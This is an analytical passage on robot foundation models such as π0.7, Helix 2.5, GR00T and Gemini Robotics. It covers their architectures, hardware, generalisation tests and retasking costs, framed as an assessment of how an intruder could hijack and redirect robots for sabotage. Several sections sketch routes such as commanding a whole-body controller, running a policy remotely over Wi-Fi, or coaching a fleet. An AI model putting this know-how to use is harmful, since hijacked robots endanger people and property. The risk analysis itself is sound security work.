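A fixed arm can reach for a low shelf without moving its base, but when a humanoid does this, its weight shifts, and its legs and waist have to move along with the arm or it falls over. Many arm policies send hand positions to a separate controller, which restricts humanoids to slow and careful movements, according to a paper on a system called LeVERB that Kadam and Parsa review. Training data is also harder to get for humanoids because teleoperating them is expensive.

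Many developers split the work between a slow network that interprets the scene and a fast one that moves the body. Nvidia's GR00T N1, from 2025, has a vision-language model that runs 10 times a second and an action module that produces 120 movements a second, in chunks of 16. Kadam and Parsa report that a chunk takes about 64 milliseconds to compute on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The 16 movements last 133 milliseconds, so computing them takes about half as long as carrying them out.

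Below these two networks there may be another whose only function is to control the whole body. SONIC is a controller of this kind with up to 42 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of π0.7. It learned to follow human movements from 700 hours of motion capture. Nvidia's release notes for the later GR00T N1.7 document whole-body control based on SONIC. The controller accepts the same kind of command from a person in a virtual-reality headset and from a vision-language-action model. An intruder who can send commands to SONIC doesn't have to work out how to keep the robot balanced, because the robot's owner has already done so.

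Connecting the layers is harder than this may suggest. LeVERB passes learned codes, which its developers call latent "verbs", from a vision-language policy to a whole-body controller. It completed 58.5 percent of a benchmark of more than 150 tasks, while a simpler two-layer system completed about 7.5 percent. An intruder who attached a new model to a humanoid's existing controller could expect similar trouble unless the model had been trained with that controller's commands.

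Other developers use a single network instead of layers. SENTINEL, which runs on Unitree's G1 humanoid, maps language and joint positions directly to low-level actions. This avoids having to match two layers, but anyone who wants to add a skill has to retrain the same network that keeps the robot standing.

Google DeepMind's models used to control only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a model that controls all of Apollo 2, a humanoid from the company Apptronik, including hands with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). When asked to put a watering can in a bin on a low shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. Parada acknowledges that the robot still has to get faster.

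A separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the job and checks progress. Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it can pass its instructions to any lower-level vision-language-action model and look things up with Google Search. The planner can therefore be used with different makes of robot, but the lower-level model still has to suit the robot's body.

### What runs on the robot

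Where these networks run determines what a robot can do after somebody cuts its connection. Kadam and Parsa compared the hardware that developers report for the main models. Every model with named hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre GPU or on Google's cloud processors. The small embedded computers that fit easily inside a robot appeared only in split systems, with the larger part of the system running elsewhere.

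π0.7 runs on an H100, a data-centre GPU. The subgoal images take four more H100s and 1.25 seconds per set. An operator who couldn't afford those could leave the images out, since the model has trained without them, but it would do worse on some unfamiliar jobs.

The model can run on the robot or on a computer elsewhere. π0 took 73 milliseconds per chunk on an onboard desktop GPU and 86 milliseconds when a mobile robot connected to the same kind of GPU over Wi-Fi. An intruder with a suitable policy could therefore run it from a van outside the building, provided the robot accepted the connection. AsyncVLA, a navigation system that runs its large model on a remote workstation and a small adapter on the robot, tolerates delays of up to six seconds.

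If the network fails, a robot that gets its chunks from a remote π0.7 and makes 50 movements a second has at most one second of planned movement left, so cutting the connection stops the job almost at once. A humanoid with a small whole-body controller on board could presumably still stay on its feet.

The original Gemini Robotics, from 2025, had a similar weakness because its backbone ran in the cloud and only a small decoder ran on the robot. Google DeepMind now also offers Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a vision-language-action model that runs entirely on the robot. Parada explains that many users need robots that work without an internet connection or network delays. Some research models are much smaller. SmolVLA, for example, has 450 million parameters and can run on consumer hardware, though small models have had their best results mainly in simulation.

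A robot with its own action model could keep working offline until its battery ran out. Without a planner, it would need its subtasks in advance. An intruder could store a list on the robot, such as "walk to the shelf" and "pick up the red box", but the robot might continue through the list even after dropping the box. Adding a small planner would help with that. Such a system would be much less capable than the onboard AGI in RAND's worst case, but it might be enough for a short act of sabotage, and the intruder wouldn't need to buy a robot.

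### From RT-2 to late 2026

Google's RT-2 introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in July 2023. It had up to 55 billion parameters, produced movements as text, and ran over a network at only one to three actions a second. That October, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. OpenVLA, released in June 2024, was trained on 970,000 of those recordings. It had only 7 billion parameters but outperformed a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2. Its developers published the model, so other laboratories could fine-tune it. In October 2024, π0 combined a vision-language model with an "action expert", a component that generates movements by flow matching. It was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data and could control robots at up to 50 movements a second.

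By late 2026, Google was working on robot control in two different ways. One was to keep improving a dedicated action model. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) presents the November release as DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, and success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent relative to an earlier model, depending on the type of task. The robot closed the lid of a toolbox 93 percent of the time but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52 percent of the time. The earlier model had scored zero on both.

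The other way is to have a general-purpose model write short commands that ordinary robot software carries out, instead of outputting joint movements itself. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon, a version of Google's Gemini 4, controls a simple arm with commands for actions such as looking at a point, grasping at given coordinates and lowering the gripper until it touches something. After each command, Argon gets a new picture from the wrist camera, overlaid with a two-centimetre grid, and writes the next one. In one demonstration it stood a fallen mug upright and put a napkin inside, which Rao describes as zero-shot control.

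Argon also used Boston Dynamics' Spot robot, fitted with an arm, to throw drink cans into a bin with a foot pedal. It built a simulated copy of the bin, practised balancing the robot on three legs in the simulation, and then had the real robot press the pedal and drop a can inside. These demonstrations prove that the method can work, but the videos don't show how often it does.

If this approach works reliably, it makes redirection easier in one respect, because an intruder could use a general AI model that has no robot-specific training. But somebody still has to provide the commands, calibrate the camera and connect the model to the robot. The available commands also limit what the model can make the robot do. If they cover only grasps, placements and slow movements, the model can't make the robot catch a falling glass.

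World-action models are a newer alternative to vision-language-action models. They predict future camera images, or a compressed form of them, along with the robot's actions. They usually start from a model that generates video, because ordinary video shows how objects fall, bend and slide even when it contains no record of a robot's movements. Kadam and Parsa list weaker language skills and heavy computing requirements among the drawbacks. DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, reached about seven predictions a second only after its developers had made it 38 times faster.

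Many recent systems combine the two approaches. π0.7 does so to some extent with its subgoal images. WLA³, from the Chinese company JD, compresses the change between two moments into 32 numbers, called a latent action, which it can extract from videos of people as well as robots. Its action expert learns to predict the latent actions and the robot's controls. Liu and colleagues found that average success on six real-robot tasks rose from 57.6 to 81.9 percent when they increased the training data from 5,000 to 20,000 hours. Human video is much easier to collect than robot demonstrations and covers far more jobs. If it can replace most of the robot data, an intruder would depend less on recordings that only the robot's owner could make. WLA³ still uses robot data to connect the latent actions to real motors.

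### What has to change for a new job

A new job may require changing one or more of the prompt, the weights, the low-level controller and the hardware. These are listed roughly from least to most effort.

A new prompt can switch the vegetable-peeling robot to slicing a courgette, because π0.7 has learned both tasks. Anyone who can give the robot instructions can make this change. A prompt can also have the robot combine learned skills in a new task, though Ai and colleagues report lower success rates on such tasks.

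A robot needs new weights when its policy lacks a skill. Training and installing them requires data, computing power and permission to replace the model, either on the robot or on the server that controls it. Sometimes only the high-level policy needs training. Ai and colleagues talked π0.7 through new kitchen jobs and used those instructions to train the high-level policy, without recording any new robot movements.

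The low-level controller rarely matters for a fixed arm, since a PD controller will follow almost any reachable target, but it matters much more for a humanoid. A controller trained to walk, crouch and reach may not be able to climb a ladder or push a heavy cart, whatever commands the policy above it sends. Developers can train a new controller in simulation and install it remotely, but a mistake in the controller can make the robot fall.

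Hardware changes still need somebody on site, but a job that seems to need a better hand may only need better model weights. π0.7 peeled vegetables, folded shirts and made espresso with simple two-fingered grippers.

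## Tests of robots on tasks and in places they were not trained for

The easiest way to redirect a robot is to give it a new prompt, but this works only if the policy can perform a task its developers didn't train it to do. The best zero-shot results so far are for familiar tasks in new places, but an intruder would often want the robot to do a new task.

### What can be new in a test

Suppose a developer has trained a robot to fold blue towels on one table. A tester could give the robot a striped bath towel (a new object), ask it to "sort out the washing" (new wording), take it to a stranger's bedroom (a new room), install the policy on a larger robot (a new embodiment) or ask it to iron the towel (a new task). The tester could also make smaller changes, such as moving the camera, raising the table or starting the arm in a different position.

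These changes test different parts of the policy, so a robot that copes with one may fail on another. With the striped towel, the backbone has to recognise an unfamiliar pattern, but the movements hardly change. With the larger robot, the towel looks the same, but the old joint angles would put the gripper in the wrong place. Ironing may need movements that appear nowhere in the training data. Physical Intelligence's paper *π0.5* (2025) says generalisation must happen at many levels, and calls it a bigger challenge for robotics than agility or dexterity.

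Even one company, Figure, has used "zero-shot" for different things. Its *Helix*, which introduced the first model of that name, emphasised objects the robot had never seen. In September 2026, Figure tested Helix 2.5 in homes that were also unfamiliar, but only on chores it had trained the robot to do.

### π0.7 in new rooms and with new instructions

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on several of these changes separately. The robots were all arms with two-finger grippers, not humanoids, so the results don't show whether a walking robot could do the same jobs.

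Ai and colleagues first tested π0.7 on jobs it had been trained to do, to see whether one general model could match specialist models that the company had tuned for one job each. At making espresso, building cardboard boxes and folding laundry, π0.7 succeeded about as often as specialists tuned with reinforcement learning, and it finished more boxes and more button-up shirts per hour. It also came close to a different set of specialists on six other jobs, including making a peanut butter sandwich and replacing a bin bag.

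An intruder who obtained this one model would therefore be able to use it for all of those jobs. But the general model learned partly by imitating the specialists, which somebody had to develop first. When the researchers trained it without recordings of earlier models at work, which include the specialists' attempts, it did significantly worse on all the tasks they compared.

The researchers then took π0.7 to four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in a row, for jobs such as tidying, opening furniture and wiping up spills. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6, and Ai and colleagues describe its success rate as high. They scored the share of instructions followed correctly, which is a more lenient measure than the share of scenarios completed. If failures were independent, a robot that followed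 each instruction 90 percent of the time would complete a series of six only 53 percent of the time.

In a separate test at an office desk, the researchers gave the models unusually worded instructions. All the models could handle plain requests such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did better than its predecessors on requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", and better still with generated subgoal images. The researchers wrote the unusual instructions because their dataset is so broad that they found it hard to tell how new an ordinary instruction was.

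The wording test closest to redirection had the robot go against its training. In the recordings, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues asked for the opposite, seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. They also asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although they had only collected data for moving it from fridge to microwave. Earlier models struggled with both requests. π0.7 could do both, though it needed subgoal images for the fridge task. An intruder would often want this kind of change, with the robot making familiar movements for the wrong purpose.

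### A familiar job on another robot, and a new job

π0.7's best-known result is folding shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier than the arms Physical Intelligence uses to record most of its data. The company had trained π0.7 on recordings of UR5e arms doing other jobs and of smaller arms folding laundry, but it had no recordings of UR5e arms folding laundry.

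π0.7 changed its technique to suit the larger arms. People who steer the small robot usually tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it, whereas π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above. In a related test, people had used one small arm to hold a bag open and the other to put a shirt in. π0.7 did the job with a single UR5e arm, which could reach over the bag.

For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten human operators from the most experienced 2 percent of their staff, with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before. Each made three attempts without practice, starting with the shirt flat on the table. Success required three folds, each aligned to within five inches (13 centimetres), and full marks for the final shape. The operators succeeded 80.6 percent of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80 percent of the time.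 With partial credit, the operators scored 90.9 percent and π0.7 scored 85.6 percent.

This is a good result, but reporting it to a decimal place overstates its precision. The operators made 30 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6 percent. The paper doesn't give the number of robot attempts. If π0.7 also had 30 and succeeded in 24, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 63 and 90 percent. The operators would presumably have improved with practice, so the test doesn't show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as someone who is used to the arms.

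The result matters for redirection because a divided market protects owners less if skills carry over from one robot body to another. It also matters because the UR5e is a conventional industrial arm. If a general policy can give it a new job without new recordings, task-specific equipment also becomes easier to redirect, and humanoids lose some of their advantage.

π0.7 also did some short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a coffee press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping headphones and spinning a desk fan. Ai and colleagues put success rates at 60 to 80 percent for unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot, while rates for familiar tasks often exceed 90 percent. Pressing a plunger is more or less a single step. A job made up of ten such steps, at 80 percent each with no retries, would succeed about 11 percent of the time.

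Longer jobs were much harder. When Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 the single instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it did part of the job after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did far better when a person supplied the plan by talking it through the steps.

The researchers also searched at length for where π0.7 had learned about air fryers. They found two of their own recordings of a robot closing one, plus some recordings of a different robot in a public dataset. They acknowledge that with so much data they can't say for certain which tasks are unseen. "New" here means nobody set out to record the task.

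In another experiment, the researchers removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks. Performance on new short tasks fell substantially, and much more than when they removed a random fifth. This suggests that π0.7 handles new tasks by recombining pieces of many old ones. An intruder's chances with a new prompt would depend on how many of the necessary pieces somebody had already recorded, and the intruder might only be able to find out by trying.

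### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure's test is more relevant to humanoids. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its Figure 03 robots do three chores in them. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video and said the robots were working "without any new training". Figure had not trained the robots in those homes, but it had already trained them to do each chore in other places.

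Helix 2.5 first learned from Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. Figure then fine-tuned it separately for each chore, which produced three policies. It fixed each policy's weights before the test and used the same weights in every home. The toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, and it worked with whatever sofa, bed and folding surface each home had. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces the rules and the counts from Figure's chart:

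| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | With Index | Without Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidy the living room | all 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Fold towels | all four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make the bed | both pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
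| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9 percent for the model without Index, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3 percent.

Figure gave no partial credit, so a towel that the robot folded but left on the table was a failure. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Staff scattered the toys and crumpled the towels without fixed starting positions, and prepared the rooms in the same way for both models. An AI model and then a person checked that the test objects did not appear in the training data for the chores. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese news report, the evaluation was also blind.

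Because one dropped toy makes the whole trial a failure, the robot's success rate on individual objects must have been well above 56 percent. If the failures were independent, a 40 percent chance of putting away all 14 toys implies a success rate of about 94 percent per toy, and a 62 percent chance of folding all four towels implies about 89 percent per towel. The robot could also recover from some mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which it missed the last object in a living room and tried again from another angle. In the same set of videos, it took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

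The comparison with the model not pretrained on Index is well controlled, since both models had the same architecture, training data for the chores and test conditions. But the model without Index started from random weights, while most developers start from a vision-language model already trained on web data, as Figure did with the previous version, Helix 02. The test therefore shows that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than starting from a vision-language model.

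Figure's comparison with Helix 02 helps a little. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched the older model's success rate with half as much data for each chore. Helix 02 had reached that rate in a single place where it had been trained, while Helix 2.5 reached it across 30 homes it had never seen. That is a large practical gain for a company, which doesn't have to collect data in every customer's house. It would also help an intruder, because a robot that needs recordings from each building is hard to use where none have been made, and Helix 2.5 seems to need much less of that preparation.

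Index probably contained many chores similar to the test tasks. 爱范儿 concludes that the robot handled each home with almost no relevant training, because no test task made up more than 1.9 percent of the pretraining data, but 1.9 percent of such a large dataset is still a lot. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, says that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate it grows by roughly 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9 percent of one day's growth is more than 950 hours. Index might contain almost nothing, though, about a job that few people do.

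Figure also trained models on one, two, four and eight portions of Index data and measured how well they predicted the robot's next movements. The error fell with each doubling, and the first three results predicted the fourth closely. Figure calls this a scaling law and hopes that more data will keep improving its robots. But the law describes prediction error, and a steady fall in that error may not bring a steady rise in finished chores. Figure compared finished chores only with and without Index data, not across different amounts of it.

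极客公园 also reports two criticisms from competitors. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics, which is developing a household robot called Memo, pointed out that Helix 2.5 failed nearly half the time, and argued that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but said the rates proved that its imitation learning doesn't generalise at all. He takes generalising to mean working in a new place every time.

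Ensslen's standard is too strict. A policy that had only memorised its training homes could hardly have made 94 beds in unfamiliar bedrooms. Zhao's point is stronger, because Sunday's own model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 percent. 极客公园 warns against comparing the two companies' results, since each Sunday trial involved folding one garment, while each Figure trial involved folding four towels and putting them in a basket. At 99.1 percent per garment, a robot would still fold four in a row about 96 percent of the time, so the number of items alone doesn't explain the gap, though differences in rooms, fabrics and robots might.

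Reliability also matters less to an intruder than to a customer. A family would not keep a robot that fails at 44 percent of its chores, particularly around glass or small children. But somebody who sends 100 hijacked robots to do something harmful may not mind if 44 of them fail, unless the failures expose the plan. Helix 2.5 has about a 56 percent chance of finishing a chore it has already learned without help. Figure's test did not measure its chance of finishing a chore outside the three.

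### When the objects move or the instruction changes

Academic tests tend to make smaller changes than a move to a new home, yet models often do far worse in them. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO-PRO alters tasks on which the researchers have already fine-tuned a model, either by swapping the positions of objects while keeping the instruction, or by naming a different object in the instruction while keeping the scene. A robot that only repeats the movements from its training fails in both cases.

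Xu and colleagues report results for four groups of tasks, and the table gives the averages. CaP-X has results for only three of the groups.

| System | Success with objects swapped | Success with a different object named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA (June 2024) | 0% | 0% |
| π0 (October 2024) | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 (April 2025) | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| CaP-X | 20% | 16% |
| APT, best version | 27% | 28% |

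These models do well on the tasks in their original form. Xu and colleagues think they fail after the changes because they have learned to ignore the instruction. Their explanation splits a policy into two parts:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ πᵖ(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

- a is the robot's movements, v is what its cameras see and ℓ is the instruction.
- πᵖ(a | v) is the probability of those movements given the images alone.
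- L(ℓ | v, a) is how well the instruction fits the images and the movements.
- ∝ means "is proportional to".

If every recording of a certain kitchen scene shows the robot picking up the bowl, a model can learn to predict the movements from the images alone. Such a model can score perfectly in training, but it will still pick up the bowl when somebody asks for the plate. Robot data makes this more likely because a recording contains thousands of images and movements but often just one instruction.

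Xu and colleagues' remedy, APT, first trains the action expert on images and movements without instructions, then adds the instructions. It has the highest average success rate in their comparison but still fails nearly three-quarters of the time. LangForce, which makes the model rely more on language, did better than π0.5 when the instruction changed and worse when the objects moved.

In CaP-X, a language model writes a program that calls on skills the robot has already learned, much as Gemini 4 Argon writes commands for an arm. CaP-X succeeded 14 to 18 percent of the time when the instruction named a different object, while π0.5 succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on the same groups of tasks. This modestly supports the idea that a general AI model could redirect a robot more easily than a new prompt to a vision-language-action model could, though CaP-X also failed most of the time.

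π0.5 did much better on a second simulated test in the same paper. The robot had to pick up an object and put it in a container, with layouts, camera positions and instructions varying at random throughout. π0.5 succeeded 84 percent of the time with familiar objects, 70 percent with new objects, and 50 percent when both the objects and the surroundings were new. π0 succeeded 30 percent of the time with new objects and 16 percent when the surroundings were also new.

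One model can therefore score from 0 to more than 80 percent on nominally the same ability, depending on the test. The simulated tests also have a bias, because Xu and colleagues were promoting a new method and benefited from low scores for existing models, just as a company selling a model benefits from high scores.

### How many trials are enough

Real robots are slow to test. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that studies usually run fewer than 15 trials per task, with only a few variations in the surroundings. A robot that succeeds in 12 of 15 trials has a measured success rate of 80 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 93 percent. The trials may also happen to take place in easy or difficult conditions.

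Liao and colleagues, at the University of Minnesota, ran 2,331 trials on a real robot to demonstrate a fuller test. They used three tasks and varied three factors: the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table's height (one, two or three inches above the robot's platform), and the camera's position (one of three). They scored each trial on a scale, for instance from 0 for complete failure to 10 for full success. This produced a map of the conditions in which the policy works, which a single average can't provide.

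Few laboratories can afford more than 700 trials per task, so the researchers looked for a shortcut. After each trial, a statistical model predicts the robot's score in every condition that they haven't yet tried, along with its uncertainty about that prediction. In the simplest version, the next trial is the one with the greatest uncertainty:

x_next = argmax σ(x)

Here x is a combination of object position, table height and camera position, σ(x) is the statistical model's uncertainty about the score at x, and argmax selects the x with the largest uncertainty. The model assumes that similar conditions give similar scores, and estimates from the results how quickly the score changes with each factor. With a budget of 100 trials, this approach typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than choosing conditions at random.

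Liao and colleagues report, from a review of earlier benchmarks, that general robot policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background. This fits Figure's results fairly well, since a new home changes the background and lighting a great deal but the robot keeps the same cameras. An intruder who installed a policy on a different model of robot would change both the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position, and could expect more trouble than one who used the original robot in another building.

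The shortcut would help a robot's owner more than an intruder. An owner can run 100 trials in a laboratory before sending out an update. An intruder who wanted to learn where a new policy works would have to buy a robot of the same kind, rely on simulation, or practise on hijacked robots and risk discovery.

### Where the companies and the academics agree

Company and academic researchers agree that robots do worse on new tasks than on familiar ones because their models tend to repeat habits from the training data, even when an instruction calls for the opposite. Ai and colleagues found this in earlier Physical Intelligence models, and Xu and colleagues found it in two of those models, π0 and π0.5. Physical Intelligence has little reason to exaggerate the failings of its earlier models, except to make its latest one look better, so this agreement is fairly convincing.

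Test results differ on how severe the problem is. Physical Intelligence reports that its π0.5 model can clean up a kitchen it has never seen, but π0.5 almost never succeeds on LIBERO-PRO when the instruction names a different object. Simulation may explain some of this difference, since simulated images and physics never quite match the real world, but training probably explains more. Before testing π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the benchmark's own recordings, which are much less varied than Physical Intelligence's data. π0.5 did far better on their pick-and-place test, which had more variety.

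If training is the main reason, an intruder who fine-tunes a published model on a small set of recordings of one job could end up with a robot that does the job in the training room but fails when somebody moves a box. To avoid this, the intruder would have to record the job in many arrangements and with many instructions, which takes more time and more access to robots.

Age also explains some of the difference. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 are each at least about a year older than π0.7 and Helix 2.5. Ai and colleagues report large improvements over π0.5 on the kind of instruction it fails to follow in simulation. The newest models would therefore not necessarily score close to zero on LIBERO-PRO too, but they might still fall well short of their companies' own results.

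The companies chose their own tasks, which is the main weakness of their tests. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, Figure picked its three chores because they combine perception, walking, handling objects and using both hands. The reason is sensible, but Figure could also have left out chores its robot did badly. The writer at 极客公园 thought the rented homes looked like 30 well-lit show flats. Figure did publish every failure in its count, whereas Ai and colleagues mostly give scores without saying how many attempts the robots made.

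An outsider can set the tasks instead, which prevents companies from choosing only what they are good at. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of increasingly difficult household challenges from the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away. Robots beat the challenges within months, which is strong evidence of progress. But once Holson had published the list, developers could collect training data for each item. Success then shows how quickly a company can teach a robot a job it has chosen to work on, but doesn't show that the robot can do an unexpected job straight away.

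In the redirection that RAND fears, a humanoid would do a job it was not trained to do in an unfamiliar building. Figure tested a humanoid in unfamiliar buildings on chores it was trained to do, and Physical Intelligence tested robot arms on jobs they were not trained to do. Multiplying the two success rates would not reliably estimate how often a humanoid would succeed at an untrained job in an unfamiliar building, because a robot that has to walk to an unfamiliar object and handle it in an unfamiliar way may fail for reasons that neither test could reveal.

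## Experiments on what it costs to teach a robot a new task

When a robot can't do a job from a new instruction alone, somebody has to teach it. Depending on the job, this may take a few spoken hints, or ten hours of demonstrations and several more hours of practice. An intruder would have to teach it too, though perhaps only once for a whole fleet.

### Changing the job of a conventional robot

Suppose a factory has an arm that loads one metal part into a press, and wants it to load a part of a different shape. An engineer may have to fit a new gripper, change the clamps and trays that hold the parts, and teach the arm its new movements with the teach pendant. The factory then has to check that the cell is still safe, since a different tool or a longer reach can put people at risk. It also has to run trial parts until the arm drops few enough of them.

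The time this takes varies widely. If the new part is similar and the old gripper still fits, a technician may only have to adjust a few positions. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting an American car plant to another product takes six to ten months, but that covers far more than robots, so a single cell should take much less. NIST attributed much of the time and cost of a changeover to custom grippers, and a better program would not remove the need for them. An intruder would at least save the time the owner spends on the safety check.

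Companies that sell learned policies say these policies avoid much of this work. One customer of Physical Intelligence describes conventional automation as "often too rigid to be practical" and says that vision-language-action models improve with more data rather than more engineering hours. The customer is promoting a product it has invested in. Collecting data also takes people's time, so whether a learned robot is cheaper to retask depends on how many hours of data the new job needs.

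### Instructions and coaching

Giving a robot a new instruction takes almost no effort. π0.7 succeeds 60 to 80 percent of the time on short tasks for which nobody deliberately collected data, but its success can depend heavily on how the instruction is worded. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can figure out tasks* quotes Shi, one of the π0.7 researchers, on an early experiment with an air fryer. The robot succeeded 5 percent of the time at first, and 95 percent of the time after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task.

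This anecdote covers one task and doesn't give the number of attempts. But if it is at all typical, a robot that fails on the first request may still have the skill, and an intruder who kept rewording the request might get the robot to use it.

Longer jobs need coaching, in which a person watches the robot and gives it one small instruction at a time. To get a sweet potato into an air fryer, the coach tells π0.7 to grasp the handle with its left hand, open the fryer, pick up the potato with its right hand, put it in and close the fryer. Ai and colleagues gave one point for each of these steps except grasping the handle. π0.7 had done only part of the job from a single instruction, but it did much better with coaching, and better still when it was also given generated subgoal images. The paper shows the coached scores only as bars on a chart, so the exact improvement is hard to state.

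Coaching works only if the model can follow each small instruction with an unfamiliar object in front of it. π0.5 and π0.6 mostly couldn't, and they scored very poorly with the same coaching.

Ai and colleagues then replaced the coach with the high-level policy. They had coached the robot through the job several times, recording the camera images and the instruction the coach gave next. They fine-tuned the policy on this record to produce the next instruction by itself. The policy then prompted π0.7 through the whole job.

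They did this for five tasks: loading the air fryer, emptying it, toasting a bagel, scooping rice into a cooker and moving food from a microwave to a fridge. The automatic version scored roughly as well as the live coaching.

An intruder in another country could coach a robot if they had access to its cameras and prompt. A few sessions would then produce a policy that could prompt every robot running the same model. But this method can only rearrange movements the model has already learned. If π0.7 had never learned to turn a knob, coaching could not get it to toast a bagel.

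### From one demonstration to several hours of them

People usually teach a robot a new movement by demonstrating it. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a single demonstration helps. The Carnegie Mellon University team started with π0.5 and ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Long benchmark, such as putting two groceries in a basket or a mug in a microwave. Without a demonstration, π0.5 failed every attempt at all ten tasks.

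After fine-tuning on one successful recording of each task, the model succeeded 33.5 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 4 percent for putting two kinds of tin in a basket to 84 percent for putting a moka pot on a stove. The robot usually went to the right object and tried the steps in the right order. It tended to fail at the details, for example by reaching a second moka pot but failing to grip it when it was at a different angle.

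Robots can learn harder tasks with more demonstrations. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 for Benjie Holson's household challenges, which included using a key, washing a greasy pan, making a peanut butter sandwich and getting through a self-closing door. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of data, and turning a sock inside out needed about eight. The robots succeeded 52 percent of the time on average and completed 72 percent of the steps.

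Physical Intelligence says it didn't do everything it could to raise the success rates. But nine hours of data presumably took more than nine hours to record, because someone has to put the sock back between attempts.

The nine hours also depend on a much larger investment in robot pretraining. An ordinary vision-language model that the company fine-tuned without that pretraining failed every task and completed only 9 percent of the steps. An intruder can teach a robot cheaply only by starting from a model that somebody else has already trained at great expense.

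Such models are fairly easy to get. When Physical Intelligence published π0 in February 2025, it expected most users to adapt the model with small to medium amounts of data from their own robots. It has since published π0.5, which the Carnegie Mellon team used. The company offers its latest models through its cloud service, which still has a waiting list. *Physical Intelligence*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, describes early users in agriculture and manufacturing who upload demonstrations, test the resulting model and use its failures to decide what to record next.

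The service makes retasking easier for a company with no machine-learning staff. It is less attractive to an intruder, because the recordings go to Physical Intelligence and the model runs on its servers. Physical Intelligence could in principle notice a suspicious job or cut the user off, but it has no such control over somebody who runs π0 or π0.5 on their own computer.

### Practice after a single demonstration

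A robot can also improve by practising a task, through reinforcement learning, but it struggles to start improving if it never succeeds. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, the robot receives −1 for every step until it finishes the task. A policy that always fails gets the same score whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. When Kowshik and colleagues skipped the demonstration and had π0.5 practise from the start, its success rate was still 0 percent when training ended.

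Their method, MIDAS, uses the demonstration to get the robot close enough to succeed occasionally. It then freezes the fine-tuned π0.5, so that its weights no longer change, and trains two small networks on top. One of them, the critic, estimates how well things will go from here if the robot makes a given set of movements. The other, the residual policy, takes the movements that π0.5 proposes and alters them. To improve the alterations, MIDAS nudges them in the direction that the critic rates more highly:

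a* = a + η ∇ₐ Q(s, a)

- s is the current situation, including π0.5's internal summary of what the cameras see.
- a is an action chunk from the residual policy.
- Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the total future reward.
- ∇ₐ Q is the change to the movements that would raise this estimate fastest.
- η is the size of the nudge.
- a* is the improved chunk, which the residual policy then learns to produce by itself.

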